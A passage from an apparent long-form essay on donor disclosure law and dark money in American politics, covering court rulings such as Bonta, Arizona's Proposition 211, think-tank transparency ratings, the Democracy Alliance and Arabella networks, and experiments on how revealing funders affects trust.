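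The trials went badly for the state. The Foundation found nearly 2,000 confidential Schedule Bs on the attorney general's public website, and its expert could open hundreds of thousands of other confidential documents by changing one digit in a web address. A contractor at the Foundation's headquarters had written online that he could easily walk into the chief executive's office and "slit his throat". The trial court found no case in which collecting Schedule Bs in advance had helped an investigation.

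In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down California's donor disclosure rule for charities by six votes to three. The Court applied exacting scrutiny, which requires a disclosure rule to have a "substantial relation" to an important government interest. The majority added that the rule must be narrowly tailored, so a state need not pick the least intrusive method available but can't demand far more than it needs. California was collecting forms from about 60,000 charities a year when it could have requested them only from charities it suspected of wrongdoing. Because this flaw affected every charity, the Court voided the rule for all of them, including those whose donors didn't object to disclosure.

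Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, accepted that the two groups' donors would be in danger if their names became public. But California had since improved its security, and she saw no proof that a confidential filing would expose anyone. She argued that in earlier cases plaintiffs first had to show a likely harm, and the Court then tested the law more strictly the more serious that harm was. She objected that the ruling gives a donor who is happy to see their name on a charity's wall the same protection as an NAACP member in the segregated South. Her objection is strongest on the scope of the ruling, since the trial evidence of threats concerned only the two groups that sued.

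*Bonta* concerned donor names that the public was never supposed to see, though people on both sides treat it as a ruling about dark money. It did not change the election rules from *Buckley* and *Citizens United*. Only three justices joined the passage applying exacting scrutiny to every kind of forced disclosure, so lower courts can still disagree about how to review other laws.

### Subpoenas from both parties

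In 2023 New Jersey's Democratic attorney general, Matthew Platkin, subpoenaed First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a religious group that runs anti-abortion pregnancy centres, for 28 categories of documents. These included the names, addresses and employers of everyone who had donated by any means other than one particular webpage. The state had received no public complaints about the group, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court rules for First Choice in landmark donor privacy decision* (2026).

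On 29 April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* that First Choice could challenge the subpoena in federal court without waiting for a state court to enforce it. The justices reasoned that such a demand discourages donors from the day it arrives. They did not decide whether the subpoena was legal, and returned the case to a lower appeals court.

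Six months later the sides were reversed. West Virginia's Republican attorney general, J. B. McCuskey, had ordered two environmental groups, West Virginia Rivers Coalition and 350.org, to hand over ten years of drafts, internal arguments and records of their allies. At first he also demanded their funders' names and the amount each had given. On 29 October Judge Joseph Goodwin blocked the subpoenas for fourteen days, noting that McCuskey had identified "no consumer who was cheated", as quoted in Reason's *Court Blocks W. Va. AG's Subpoena to Environmentalist Nonprofits* (2026).

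These two cases are better arguments for donor privacy than anything the Kochs' lawyers said about California. In each, a state attorney general used his powers to demand private files from a group he opposed in a political fight.

### What nonprofits report now

Until 2020, 501(c)(4)s had to give the IRS their major donors' names in confidence. The IRS then dropped this requirement for most nonprofits other than 501(c)(3)s, according to *Americans For Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) by the Institute for Free Speech, which had long sought the change. The 501(c)(4)s must still keep the names in their own records, and an auditor can ask for them. The Supreme Court's decision in *Bonta* did not affect what charities file with the IRS, as Steptoe's *Supreme Court Strikes Down California Donor Disclosure Rules for Charities* points out.

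| Type of group | Donors it must name to the federal government | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Major donors, to the IRS | Names and amounts |
| Other 501(c)(3) charity, including a sponsor of donor-advised funds | Major donors, to the IRS | Amounts at most |
| 501(c)(4) or trade association | None routinely | Amounts at most |
| Super PAC | Donors of more than $200, to the Federal Election Commission | Names and amounts |

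A 501(c)(4) that buys its own election advertisements must name anyone who gave to influence a federal election. Donors can usually avoid disclosure by giving for general purposes.

### Tracing money to its source

The DISCLOSE Act, which Democrats in Congress have proposed in various forms since 2010, would close much of this gap. It would require groups that spend heavily on elections to name donors of $10,000 or more, including donors whose money passed through other groups first. Recent versions also cover advertisements about judicial nominees. In September 2022, a month after the Marble gift became public, a Senate vote to advance the bill split 49 to 49, short of the 60 votes needed. Democrats take over the Senate in January 2027, but to pass the bill they will still need Republican votes there and a president willing to sign it.

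Arizona didn't wait for Congress. In 2022, 72% of its voters approved Proposition 211, a figure given in the Maricopa County Superior Court's *Montenegro v. Fontes* (2026). Suppose Ruth Hale, the fictional donor who wanted to stay anonymous, gives $1 million to a 501(c)(4), which passes it to a second nonprofit that buys television advertisements in the race for governor of Arizona. The law would then work like this:

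- The second nonprofit comes under the law once it spends more than $50,000 on statewide campaigns in an election cycle.
- Before it spends a gift on campaigning, it must warn the donor and allow 21 days to opt out, unless the donor agrees sooner in writing.
- It must report every original donor of more than $5,000, along with the groups that passed the money on, so Hale's name appears beside the 501(c)(4)'s.
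- Its advertisements must name its three largest original donors.

Donors who face a serious risk of physical harm can stay anonymous. In *Center for Arizona Policy v. Arizona Secretary of State* (2026), the justices of the Arizona Supreme Court noticed an odd gap in the law. The 501(c)(4) has to disclose where its money came from only if the second nonprofit asks in writing, and the law doesn't expressly require the second nonprofit to ask.

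On 29 June 2026, that court ruled four to three that the law was not invalid for everyone. It let two conservative nonprofits and two anonymous donors continue arguing that the law violates their own free speech rights under the state constitution. Americans for Prosperity and its foundation filed a brief in the case.

A rule like Arizona's would have made the 2012 California scheme, which depended on passing money between nonprofits without instructions, much harder to carry out. But it covers only campaign advertising and other election media. If a donor paid a think tank to write against a tax, nobody in Arizona would have to report it, and ideas networks mostly work this way.

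Since 2018, about twenty other states, most of them Republican, have passed laws that generally forbid state agencies to collect or release the names of nonprofits' donors, with exceptions for campaign finance rules.

### Whose names the public needs

Donor privacy has supporters well outside the Koch network. Hundreds of organisations backed the two charities in *Bonta*, from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) to a legal fund for opponents of same-sex marriage. The ACLU supports abortion rights but sided with First Choice on the First Amendment, according to WHYY's *Supreme Court sides with N.J. anti-abortion center raising 1st Amendment fears*. The best argument for privacy is that one attorney general may collect a list of donors to catch fraud, and a successor may use it to punish opponents.

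Supporters of disclosure can point out that 34% of the think tank witnesses before the House Foreign Affairs Committee between 2021 and 2024 came from organisations that disclosed no donors, according to the Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money*. Many such think tanks say their scholars are independent, but legislators can't check this without the donors' names. Disclosure is also less risky for large donors than for small ones, since a billionaire can afford security and can't easily lose a job over a donation.

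A law could address most concerns about both hidden influence and donor privacy by naming only very large donors, such as those who give $100,000 or more, and keeping the exemption for people in real danger. California's $5,000 threshold covered many donors who had little power.

Neither party has been consistent on donor disclosure. Justice Antonin Scalia, an early faculty adviser to the Federalist Society, argued in a 2010 case about petition signatures that democracy needs people with the courage to take political positions in public. When *Bonta* was decided eleven years later, the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy published a post titled *The Conservatives and Liberals Swap Places on Privacy*. Conservative officials still want exposure when the money is foreign. In *Letter to DOJ re* (2026), the Nebraska Attorney General asked the Justice Department to investigate 37 American organisations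 that had received money from a British-based charity with alleged ties to China.

### Britain and the European Union

British law doesn't require think tanks to publish their donors. Those that are charities file accounts with the Charity Commission, but the accounts don't have to name donors. Groups that spend above a set amount on election campaigning must register and report the larger donations they receive for it. Ministers also publish lists of their meetings with outside groups, so people can learn that a think tank met a minister but not who paid for its research. openDemocracy, a British news site, found that the Adam Smith Institute, the Institute of Economic Affairs, Policy Exchange, the Legatum Institute and the TaxPayers' Alliance had more than 100 meetings with ministers between them from 2012 to 2022.

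Organisations that want to meet EU commissioners or obtain lobbying passes to the European Parliament have to join the EU's Transparency Register. A think tank on the register must name any donor who gave more than €10,000 and more than 10% of its budget. A think tank with a budget of €2 million can therefore leave out donors who gave €200,000 or less.

Organisations supply the information in the EU register themselves, and some have lied. Transparify's *Featured Five-Star Transparency* describes a fake think tank that joined the register without disclosing that its money came from the Ukrainian government of the time. Still, the EU expects some disclosure from think tanks that take no part in elections, while American and British law does not.

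### Stars and grades

Campaigners have tried to shame think tanks into publishing funding details that the law lets them keep private. Transparify, founded in the country of Georgia, rated think tanks from zero to five stars on how fully their websites showed who funded them, with how much and for what. At least two graduates checked each site separately. Transparify's *How Transparent are Think Tanks* (2014) found that some major think tanks were still less open about their finances than they could be. The group last updated its ratings in 2018.

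Who Funds You?, a British project, grades think tanks from A to E on how openly they disclose their funding. To get an A, a think tank must name every funder who gave £5,000 or more and state the exact amounts. Those that publish almost nothing get an E. The five think tanks in openDemocracy's count of ministerial meetings all got an E in 2022. In October 2026 the project added an E* for organisations that seem to have hidden their funding deliberately. It can't afford to cover every British think tank, so it now concentrates on the most influential and most secretive.

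The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that opposes what it sees as a militarised foreign policy, rates American think tanks for transparency with five yes-or-no questions. It gave itself four stars. Of the 50 think tanks in its first study, 18 got no stars. One was the American Enterprise Institute, a prominent conservative think tank, although a moderator at one of its events had thanked the weapons makers Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman for their support.

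The Brookings Institution publishes its donors' names but allows some donors to stay anonymous. A list from Brookings (2026) includes two anonymous gifts of between $1 million and $2 million in the second half of 2025. Brookings does not allow companies or governments to give anonymously.

### Two think tanks on the same test

The IEA faces more accusations than any other Tufton Street think tank. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington has a large AI policy programme, partly funded by Open Philanthropy. Quincy has rated CNAS but not the IEA. The IEA's answers here follow from its E grade.

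| Quincy's question | IEA | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| Does it publish a list of donors? | No | Yes |
| Is the list free of anonymous donors of $10,000 or more? | No list | Yes |
| Does it update the list every year? | No list | Yes |
| Does it give exact amounts? (two stars) | No | No |
| If not, does it use at least four funding ranges? (one star) | No | Yes |
| **Stars** | **0** | **4** |

CNAS would probably get a B on the British scale, a grade open to organisations that name all their funders and give the amounts in broad ranges. Anyone can look up whether an AI company or an AI safety donor supports CNAS, which is an advantage over the IEA.

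The score is much weaker evidence of whether donors shape the work. In 2016 CNAS received $250,000 to write a private report on whether the United Arab Emirates should join an agreement restricting missile and drone exports. Its chief executive had sent the Emirati ambassador the proposal and asked whether it was "what you had in mind". The ambassador later praised the report for helping to "push the debate in the right direction". The public learned of this from leaked emails, and even a complete list of donors would not have revealed these exchanges.

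A think tank can also earn a high rating without naming the original donor if the money came through an intermediary. If Hale's $1 million reached a think tank through a donor-advised fund, the think tank could list the fund's sponsor, give the exact amount and still earn all five of Quincy's stars. Who Funds You?'s *Methodology* deals with this better by capping the rating at B for any organisation that gets more than a third of its funding from such sources, and at C for any that gets more than two-thirds.

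None of the raters can be sure that the donor lists are complete. Who Funds You?'s *FAQs* says the project does not know whether organisations are telling the truth.

Quincy also runs a database of think tank funding, which by 2026 covered 75 foreign policy think tanks, according to beSpacific's *New Research*. It records only gifts from foreign governments, the US government and military contractors, because Quincy lacked the resources to track every donor. It would therefore omit a $10 million gift from Charles Koch or Coefficient Giving, even though it would include $10,000 from Lockheed Martin.

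## Rival networks built to copy the accused ones

Quincy and the other raters publish funding details to embarrass think tanks, but an opponent can also use those details to copy the think tanks. Since the 1990s, American liberals have investigated the conservative networks, decided that they worked and built similar networks of their own. Conservatives then investigated the liberal networks, and one conservative copied what he found.

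### The memo that few people read

On 23 August 1971 Lewis Powell, a corporate lawyer in Virginia, sent a confidential memo to a friend at the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. He warned that critics in universities and the press were attacking capitalism, and urged the Chamber to recruit sympathetic scholars, monitor the media and fight back in court. Within two months President Nixon nominated him to the Supreme Court. The newspaper columnist Jack Anderson exposed the memo in September 1972, according to Washington and Lee University's *Powell Memorandum*.

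Many liberals treat the memo as the blueprint for nearly every conservative institution that followed. Mark Schmitt, a former policy director at George Soros's Open Society Institute, argued in The American Prospect (2005) that this is largely a legend. Most histories of the American right give the memo no importance, and a biography of Powell does not discuss it. After Anderson's columns, people seem to have forgotten it until 1993, when a liberal group, the Alliance for Justice, described it in a report on conservative money in the law.

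In Schmitt's view, "there was no plan, just a lot of people writing their own memos". He could confidently trace only one institution to Powell's memo, the Pacific Legal Foundation, a conservative law firm founded in 1973. Powell reportedly "stirred up" the brewer Joseph Coors, but Coors had already committed money to what became the Heritage Foundation. Powell also wanted the Chamber to do most of the work, and it didn't.

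His case is strong on institutions but weaker on businessmen's attitudes, since he accepts that Powell probably persuaded some of them to take more interest in politics. *The Powell Memo was good, actually*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, still calls the memo influential, though such think tanks have reason to like the idea that they have distinguished origins.

Schmitt also argued, persuasively, that liberals revived the memo because it made conservative success look like a plan that someone else could carry out. According to Philanthropy Daily, one book about the memo ends with the author's own version, addressed to "Progressive Americans".

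### Forty slides

The memo reached rich liberals through Rob Stein, a former chief of staff at the Commerce Department under President Clinton. By 2003 he had a presentation called "The Conservative Message Machine's Money Matrix". Washington Monthly's *New Democrats* (2004) quotes the journalist Matt Bai's description of it. In about 40 slides, Stein argued that a handful of families, including the Coorses, had laid the foundation for a $300 million network of policy centres, advocacy groups and media outlets.

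Much of this came from exposés. Stein drew on reports by the liberal watchdog People for the American Way and similar groups, and added his own research, according to New Matilda's *Catching Up with the Republicans* (2006). He used the reports, which the groups' researchers had written as warnings, to make a business case.

Sally Covington had made many of the same points in a 1997 report for NCRP, a group that monitors foundations, but few funders changed course, according to NCRP's *Powerless*. Her audience was mostly professional grant-makers, while Stein spoke to wealthy individuals alarmed by President George W. Bush and used language familiar from their work. He called the big conservative donors "philanthropic venture capitalists", according to The Nation's *Big $$ for Progressive Politics*. The magazine added that a lack of money was not the problem, because the five largest liberal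 foundations outspent their conservative counterparts ten to one.

### A club for donors

On 13 December 2004, a month after Bush's re-election, Stein met 25 rich donors at a Washington hotel. The Democracy Alliance began the next month. Members, called partners, paid a $25,000 entry fee and $30,000 a year in dues, and promised at least $200,000 a year to groups that the Alliance recommended. The Alliance also copied the accused networks' secrecy by discouraging partners from talking to reporters and making the groups sign nondisclosure agreements.

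It did not copy the Koch network's way of deciding where money went. Koch donors mostly gave to organisations that the Kochs' own people ran. Each Alliance partner chose from a list, and partners lobbied to get their favourite causes onto it. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues obtained the Alliance's internal figures:

| Year | Given to recommended groups | Number of groups | Average per group |
|---|---|---|---|
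| 2005 | $32.9 million | 9 | $3.7 million |
| 2011 | $45.2 million | 33 | $1.4 million |
| 2016 | $71.0 million | 43 | $1.7 million |

In 2016, partners gave another $75 million to groups on a second, much longer list. At one conference, ten people spoke in a single session, and six of them led groups that hoped to keep their funding.

Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that the Koch network changed American politics much more than the Alliance did, in large part because of the Alliance's rules. Koch donors also disagreed with each other, for example about gay marriage and Donald Trump, but the Kochs kept divisive subjects off the programme. The researchers therefore reject the simpler explanation that rich conservatives agree with each other and rich liberals do not.

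James Piereson, who ran the conservative Olin Foundation for many years, thought the liberals had misread the evidence. He told the Nation that conservatives succeeded because of their ideas, not their tactics. He also said that his foundation had made many early grants without knowing whether they would work. One helped pay for the 1982 conference that launched the Federalist Society. The Alliance needed about a hundred rich people to agree, which made gambles like that difficult. Piereson had an obvious interest in crediting ideas over money, but his description of how the foundation made grants fits Schmitt's account of a movement without a master plan.

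### Copies of particular organisations

The American Constitution Society grew out of a student club at Georgetown University, founded in 1999 partly to counter the local Federalist Society chapter. The law professor Peter Rubin turned it into a national organisation in 2001, after the Supreme Court settled the 2000 presidential election in Bush's favour. It now has more than 250 student and lawyer chapters, according to Georgetown Law (2026). A co-founder wrote in The Nation's *ACS v. Federalists* that the group used many of the Federalist Society's "undeniably successful techniques", but for liberal ends.

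John Podesta, another former Clinton aide, founded the Center for American Progress in 2003 as a liberal answer to the Heritage Foundation. It copied Heritage's combination of policy research and quick, aggressive publicity. The Democracy Alliance's partners committed $5 million a year to it for three years. By April 2005, the conservative journalist Byron York was counting it as part of a "Vast Left-Wing Conspiracy" in WBUR's *A Left-Wing Conspiracy?* (2005).

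Former aides to Hillary Clinton and Barack Obama started Demand Justice in 2018 and modeled it on the Judicial Crisis Network, which had run ads supporting Trump's judges. Demand Justice hoped to raise $10 million in its first year and to make progressives as zealous about the courts as conservatives were, according to a New York Times report excerpted on Election Law Blog. That summer it planned to spend at least $5 million opposing Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court. In *Liberal activists embrace 'dark money' in Supreme Court fight*, Lee (2018) quotes its director, Brian Fallon, as expecting conservatives to outspend his side by six or seven to one rather than twenty to one.

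Demand Justice disclosed less about its donations than the Judicial Crisis Network, whose tax returns at least showed the size of its largest contributions. Because Demand Justice was legally part of another nonprofit, the Sixteen Thirty Fund, outsiders could not see who gave to it or how much.

### How the Arabella funds worked

Arabella Advisors, a for-profit consulting firm in Washington, managed the Sixteen Thirty Fund and three other nonprofits until the firm's restructuring in 2025. The nonprofits' main service was fiscal sponsorship, in which an established nonprofit receives money for a project that has no tax-exempt status of its own and handles its legal work and accounts. Much of this work has nothing to do with elections. In 2020 the James Beard Foundation, which gives awards to chefs, wanted to help restaurants survive the pandemic. The New Venture Fund, Arabella's largest charity,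 acted as its sponsor, and together they gave 312 restaurants $15,000 each, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *$1 Billion in Gifts Attracts New Attention to the Rules on Charities* (2022).

The same arrangement suits a political campaign that wants to start quickly and attract little notice. The project does not have to apply to the IRS, and the sponsor's tax return covers it.

The New Venture Fund also gave the Sixteen Thirty Fund $86 million in 2020. Donors to the New Venture Fund, a 501(c)(3), can deduct their gifts, while donors to the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a 501(c)(4), cannot. A donor in the top federal tax bracket who gave the New Venture Fund $10 million could save up to $3.7 million in tax, and the fund could then pass the money on. By law, the Sixteen Thirty Fund had to spend the grant on charitable work, such as nonpartisan voter education, but each grant dollar spent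 that way freed one of its other dollars for politics.

In 2018 the Sixteen Thirty Fund raised $143 million, more than a third of it from a single anonymous gift of $51.7 million. It set up groups such as Floridians for a Fair Shake and Michigan Families for Economic Prosperity, which attacked Republican members of Congress over health care and taxes. Politico used corporation records to trace them all to the fund's office in Washington. The groups had broadcast 6,885 television advertisements that year by the time Politico published its story, which Election Law Blog excerpted.

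One organisation in Washington created all these groups and gave them local names. Although the groups did have local members, this is clearer evidence of disguised coordination than anyone has produced against the Atlas Network.

In 2020 the Sixteen Thirty Fund gave out $410 million, Politico reported in a story quoted in Political Wire's *Liberal ‘Dark Money’ Group Spent $400M In 2020* (2021). About $61 million went to super PACs. According to Election Law Blog, a New York Times analysis found that 15 leading nonprofits aligned with Democrats spent more than $1.5 billion that year, compared with roughly $900 million for 15 aligned with Republicans.

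One known donor is the Swiss-born billionaire Hansjörg Wyss. Hostile coverage in The American Conservative put his foundation's assets at $2.2 billion in 2018. American law forbids foreign nationals to spend money on elections, but they may give to a 501(c)(4) for other purposes. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Arabella Founder Eric Kessler* (2024) describes Wyss as one of the foreign billionaires whose money reached left-leaning groups through Arabella's clients. That is legal if his gifts paid only for work unrelated to elections, but outsiders can't check this because the money goes into the same organisation as other donors' gifts.

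### The charge comes back

The Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates liberal philanthropy, mapped the Arabella funds much as liberals had mapped the "Kochtopus". The center called the funds a "left-wing leviathan" in *Big Money in Dark Shadows* (2019) and wrote in *The Shadow Over America* (2020) that conservatives who had been on the defensive against Senator Sheldon Whitehouse now had ammunition. Ludwig, one of the center's writers, reported with satisfaction that Whitehouse had conceded dark money was a problem "on both sides of the aisle".

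The group was right about the hidden donors, but its totals had the same fault as the largest figures for AI safety. It calculated that the four funds spent $648 million in 2019 and compared this with the Democratic National Committee's spending. That figure covered all the funds' charitable projects, including the New Venture Fund's largest, a group of billionaires who pay for work on women's equality around the world.

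Arabella's founder, Eric Kessler, told the Chronicle that the firm only provided services and that it was "laughable" to think it told the biggest philanthropists what to do. He also supported the DISCLOSE Act, which would reveal many of the donors his firm's clients had kept anonymous. Lee Bodner, the New Venture Fund's president, said that the Koch network, unlike his fund, ran "top-down" to serve one agenda. His description suits a charity with hundreds of unrelated projects, but it doesn't fit the Sixteen Thirty Fund's advertising groups well.

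In August 2025 Wired reported that the Sixteen Thirty Fund was paying Democratic social media influencers up to $8,000 a month through a programme called Chorus. The contracts forbade them to reveal the payments, according to Slashdot's *A Dark Money Group Is Secretly Funding High-Profile Democratic Influencers*. The fund told The Daily Signal that Chorus was doing "crucial work to spread a pro-democracy message". Most of the influencers probably believed what they posted, but their followers had no way of knowing that a political group was paying the influencers. In 2026 the NRSC, the Republicans' Senate campaign committee, was still attacking the Democrats' "dark-money machine" in a press release. By then nonprofits with secret donors had become normal on every side, including the AI industry's side, where Leading the Future operated.

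In January 2020 Leonard Leo said that he and a business partner had come across Arabella in tax filings, studied its structure and been impressed. Axios' *Leonard Leo to shape new conservative network* (2020) reported that they were building a replica. They set up a for-profit consultancy, CRC Advisors, to work with two renamed nonprofits, the Concord Fund and the 85 Fund. The Concord Fund had been the Judicial Crisis Network, which liberals had built Demand Justice to match, and the new structure was taken from Demand Justice's sponsor.

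### Why money was not enough

Liberals successfully copied conservatives' fundraising. By 2020, Democrats' allies were raising more secret money than Republicans' allies, and Democrats won the presidency and the Senate. The money may have helped them win, but the pandemic and an unpopular president also helped.

The Center for American Progress also supplied people to government, as a Heritage-style think tank is supposed to do. Podesta co-chaired Obama's transition team in 2008, and many of the Center's staff took jobs in the new administration.

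The American Constitution Society also placed members in government. Obama's first attorney general, Eric Holder, was a member, as the ABA Journal noted. But no Democratic president has treated it the way Trump treated the Federalist Society in 2016, when he promised that the group would pick his judges. Part of the reason is that donors never gave the American Constitution Society much money. Surf Wiki's *American Constitution Society* puts its 2024 budget at $4.73 million. The Sixteen Thirty Fund gave out more than 80 times as much in 2020, so liberal donors spent far more on copying the conservatives' campaigns than on copying their legal society.

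The Society's members also lacked a shared method of interpretation. Most Federalist Society members favour some form of originalism, the view that judges should apply the Constitution's words as people understood them at the time. Originalists disagree about many things, but a president's advisers can tell from a candidate's opinions whether the candidate argues that way. Liberal lawyers agreed more about results, such as protecting abortion rights, than about a method for reaching them. Heather Gerken, an early faculty adviser to the Society's Harvard chapter, told Harvard Law School that the left had not been "nearly as organized or as coherent".

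Some liberals tried to fix this by starting a legal group that would argue from the Constitution's text. In Constitutional Accountability Center's *Liberals launch firm for constitutional fights*, the Yale law professor Akhil Amar supported the group and said the text was "not the unique inheritance of conservatives". The group won respect among lawyers, but Democratic presidents did not require their judicial nominees to share its approach.

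Liberals also had less need of a gatekeeper, because they already had professors, clinics and contacts in the law schools who could recommend candidates. Conservatives had built the Federalist Society because they felt shut out of those schools. A young liberal lawyer could become a judge without joining the American Constitution Society. President Biden appointed 235 federal judges, one more than Trump in his first term, and Paige Herwig, a former Demand Justice lawyer, helped to manage the nominations in his White House. These rival networks therefore had some influence over who became a judge, but it depended on a president who already wanted similar judges.

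The important difference was at the Supreme Court, where Trump appointed three justices in four years and Biden appointed one. Part of that difference came from deaths and retirements, and the rest came from Senate Republicans, who refused to consider Merrick Garland in 2016 and then confirmed Amy Coney Barrett eight days before the 2020 election. Demand Justice campaigned against Brett Kavanaugh and Barrett and lost because the Republicans had the votes.

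In 2026 Demand Justice announced a $3 million campaign against Trump's next Supreme Court nominee, before he had named one, and planned to increase it to $15 million once a seat became vacant. Its president, Josh Orton, said in the group's *First-Ever Preemptive SCOTUS Opposition Campaign Includes Prominent Democratic Pollsters* (2026) that Republicans had spent 40 years on the courts: "they funded it, built the infrastructure, and won." A Senate majority that refused to consider the nominee, as Republicans did with Merrick Garland, would do more to keep the seat open than any amount of advertising.

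## Whether exposing a funder lowers public trust

Liberals and conservatives have spent decades exposing each other's donors, partly in the hope that people will trust a message less once they know who paid for it. People in experiments usually do trust it less, but the experimenters put the funder's name beside the message. Most voters, officials and students rarely see the two together.

### Attack advertisements

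Researchers have mostly tested election advertisements, because they can change the sponsor's name and nothing else. *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (Dowling and Wichowsky, 2013) used a real advertisement from Missouri's 2010 Senate race, in which the Republican super PAC American Crossroads attacked the Democrat Robin Carnahan. According to Raw Story's *Disclosing donors hurts political attack ads but keeping them secret hurts worse* (2013), 1,213 people watched it. Some then saw a list of the group's five largest donors, with amounts, and others read news articles about the group.

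The list of donors made the attack less effective, but an article naming the top donors had no apparent effect. An article about the group keeping its donors secret did more damage than the list. This was only one experiment, and the names may have meant nothing to most of the participants.

Attacks on a candidate can work better when they come from an unfamiliar group than from the rival candidate, even if nobody is hiding anything. Washington Monthly's *Are Attack Ads by Independent Groups More Effective?* (2012) describes an experiment by Deborah Jordan Brooks and Michael Murov, who attributed the same attack either to the rival candidate or to an invented group, "Citizens for a Better State Government". The group's version worked better because viewers turned against a candidate who attacked in person. They did not find the group's version more persuasive. In three further experiments,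 reported in *Attacks without consequence?* (2015), Dowling and Wichowsky also found that candidates gain when a group attacks for them, most likely because many voters don't connect the group with the candidate.

Disclosing donors can cancel the advantage that a group's attack ad has over a candidate's. *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (Ridout, Franz and Fowler, 2015) used an ad from a fictional campaign and varied its sponsor, the group's donors and how viewers learned about those donors. Once viewers knew who the donors were, the group's attack was only as effective as a candidate's. Groups with small donors did no better than groups with large ones, so viewers were probably not just punishing wealth.

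The two research teams then worked together. Dowling, Fowler and colleagues (2016), in *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising*, recruited 2,020 people online and showed them an attack on an invented state senator, with one of several endings:

- The usual label, which names only the group, made no difference compared with no label at all. Lesenyie, who tested labels modelled on various state laws, mostly found the same.
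- A label naming millionaire donors seemed to soften the attack about as much as naming the rival candidate did, but the difference from no label was not statistically significant.
- A label saying that the group "does not disclose the identity of its donors" did almost nothing to protect the senator, who got more votes when the label named the donors.

The weak result for the secrecy label conflicts with the 2013 experiment. The researchers suspected that the label was too subtle, and a whole article about secrecy is harder to miss.

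All these effects were small compared with the effect of the attack itself, which lowered the senator's rating by more than one point on a five-point scale whatever the label. About 290 people saw each version, and 16% of participants supported the senator, so support had to differ by about six percentage points between two versions to be statistically significant. The experiment could therefore have missed effects that matter in real elections, many of which are closer than that.

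Politicians seem to think that secret money loses them votes in some races. The law professor Abby Wood, whose studies found that voters consider campaign finance transparency when choosing candidates, notes that candidates from Donald Trump to Elizabeth Warren rejected help from dark money groups in primaries. They accepted it, or planned to, in the general election. That makes sense if secrecy matters most to voters who otherwise like the candidates about equally.

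### When the message is research

Ideas networks mostly fund research, where people react more strongly to conflicts of interest. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 American adults and a large sample of academic economists. Each participant read nine short descriptions of findings and said how much they believed each one. They then learned of a possible conflict of interest and said how it changed their trust. On average, trust in the economics findings fell by 34% among the public, 29% among ordinary academic economists and 25% among leading ones.

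The size of a payment had surprisingly little effect on trust. One description was of a researcher who had studied a trading strategy and taken money from a company that used such strategies. A $10,000 consulting fee reduced trust by 37%, and a $1 million fee reduced it by 44%. The right to review results mattered more. When a company supplied the data for a study and kept that right, trust fell by 52%, but when it gave up the right, trust rose by 12%.

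So people distinguish between a donor who pays for work and one who can interfere with it, and investigators of ideas networks should too. On this evidence, the donors' seats on hiring committees at George Mason probably reduced trust in its economists more than the size of Charles Koch's gifts did. A funder could also gain trust by publishing a contract that gives it no say over the results.

The percentages are less precise than they look. The researchers asked people directly how the disclosure had changed their trust, which encourages them to say that it had. They also chose the numbers themselves, counting a finding someone "somewhat" distrusted as having lost 20% of its trust and one they "seriously" distrusted as having lost 50%. The comparisons between kinds of conflict of interest are more reliable than the totals. In nearly all the descriptions the author had disclosed the conflict,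 so the survey does not show what happens when a newspaper reveals one that the author concealed. It would be natural to expect a larger loss of trust in that case.

Alejandro Chafuen of the Atlas Network thought people would believe a think tank's survey but not a drug company's. *The UK public’s trust in tobacco industry involvement in science* gives his theory some support. Its researchers asked 1,580 people in Britain about the cigarette company Philip Morris International, a foundation with tobacco industry funding and the charity Cancer Research UK. People trusted the foundation more than the company, but they trusted it less once they understood who funded it.

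Outside experiments, many people do not trust think tanks to begin with. Transparify's *Citizens Demand Think Tank Transparency, Too* describes a survey of more than 2,000 Americans in which a fifth trusted think tanks and 56% did not know whether to. Only 20% of people without a high school diploma said they knew about think tanks, compared with 57% of those with college degrees. In a survey cited by the Quincy Institute, people's main reason for doubting policy experts was that an expert "may have a hidden agenda", followed by unclear funding. Transparify and Quincy both campaign for disclosure, and respondents may give the reasons that sound most responsible. Still, the answers suggest that the public's suspicion is general. People can distrust experts with hidden funders without having heard of the Koch brothers, and years of speeches against the Kochs could lower trust in them only among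 people who knew who they were.

### Civil servants and senators

Officials know think tanks by name, so a name alone can change how they read a report. The political scientist Carey Doberstein showed this with civil servants in British Columbia and describes the work in Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?*. The civil servants read excerpts of research on the minimum wage and on income splitting, which lets couples share income for tax purposes, and rated the excerpts' credibility. For half of the civil servants, Doberstein switched the authors' names and left the text unchanged.

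When correctly attributed, a report by the Fraser Institute, one of Atlas's larger partners, got the lowest rating of the minimum-wage papers. When civil servants thought that University of Toronto academics had written it, the odds of a higher rating nearly quadrupled. For example, if 30% of readers found the report credible under the institute's name, just over 60% would do so under the university's. A left-leaning think tank's name also lowered ratings. When Doberstein attributed a real University of Toronto paper to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, the odds of a higher rating fell by 68%.

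Doberstein revealed no donors, so his experiment measures how much a source's reputation can lower trust, not how much exposing its funder does. It helps explain why donors pay for university centres. A donor who wants civil servants to believe a finding will usually do better funding a professor than a think tank, even if both would have written the same thing. Doberstein thought the civil servants were right to be wary of think tanks but relied too heavily on the source's name, and might be giving academics "a free pass".

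Elected officials are different because many want to know which side a source is on. When researchers sent Spanish local policymakers identical information about a cheap and effective policy, those who received it from a think tank that shared their ideology were over 65% more likely to adopt the policy than those who received nothing. Information from a think tank on the other side had no such effect. Revealing a think tank's political ties could therefore have increased its influence over the half of these policymakers who shared its ideology.

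The Federalist Society's name also attracts some politicians and repels others. In 35,602 Senate votes on judicial nominees between 1991 and 2020, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support nominees with ties to the Society, and the most conservative Republicans were especially likely to. Democrats would have opposed many of these nominees for their views anyway. But a Democratic report showing how many of Trump's judges belonged to the Society also gave Republican senators a reason to support them.

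### The Supreme Court after "Captured Courts"

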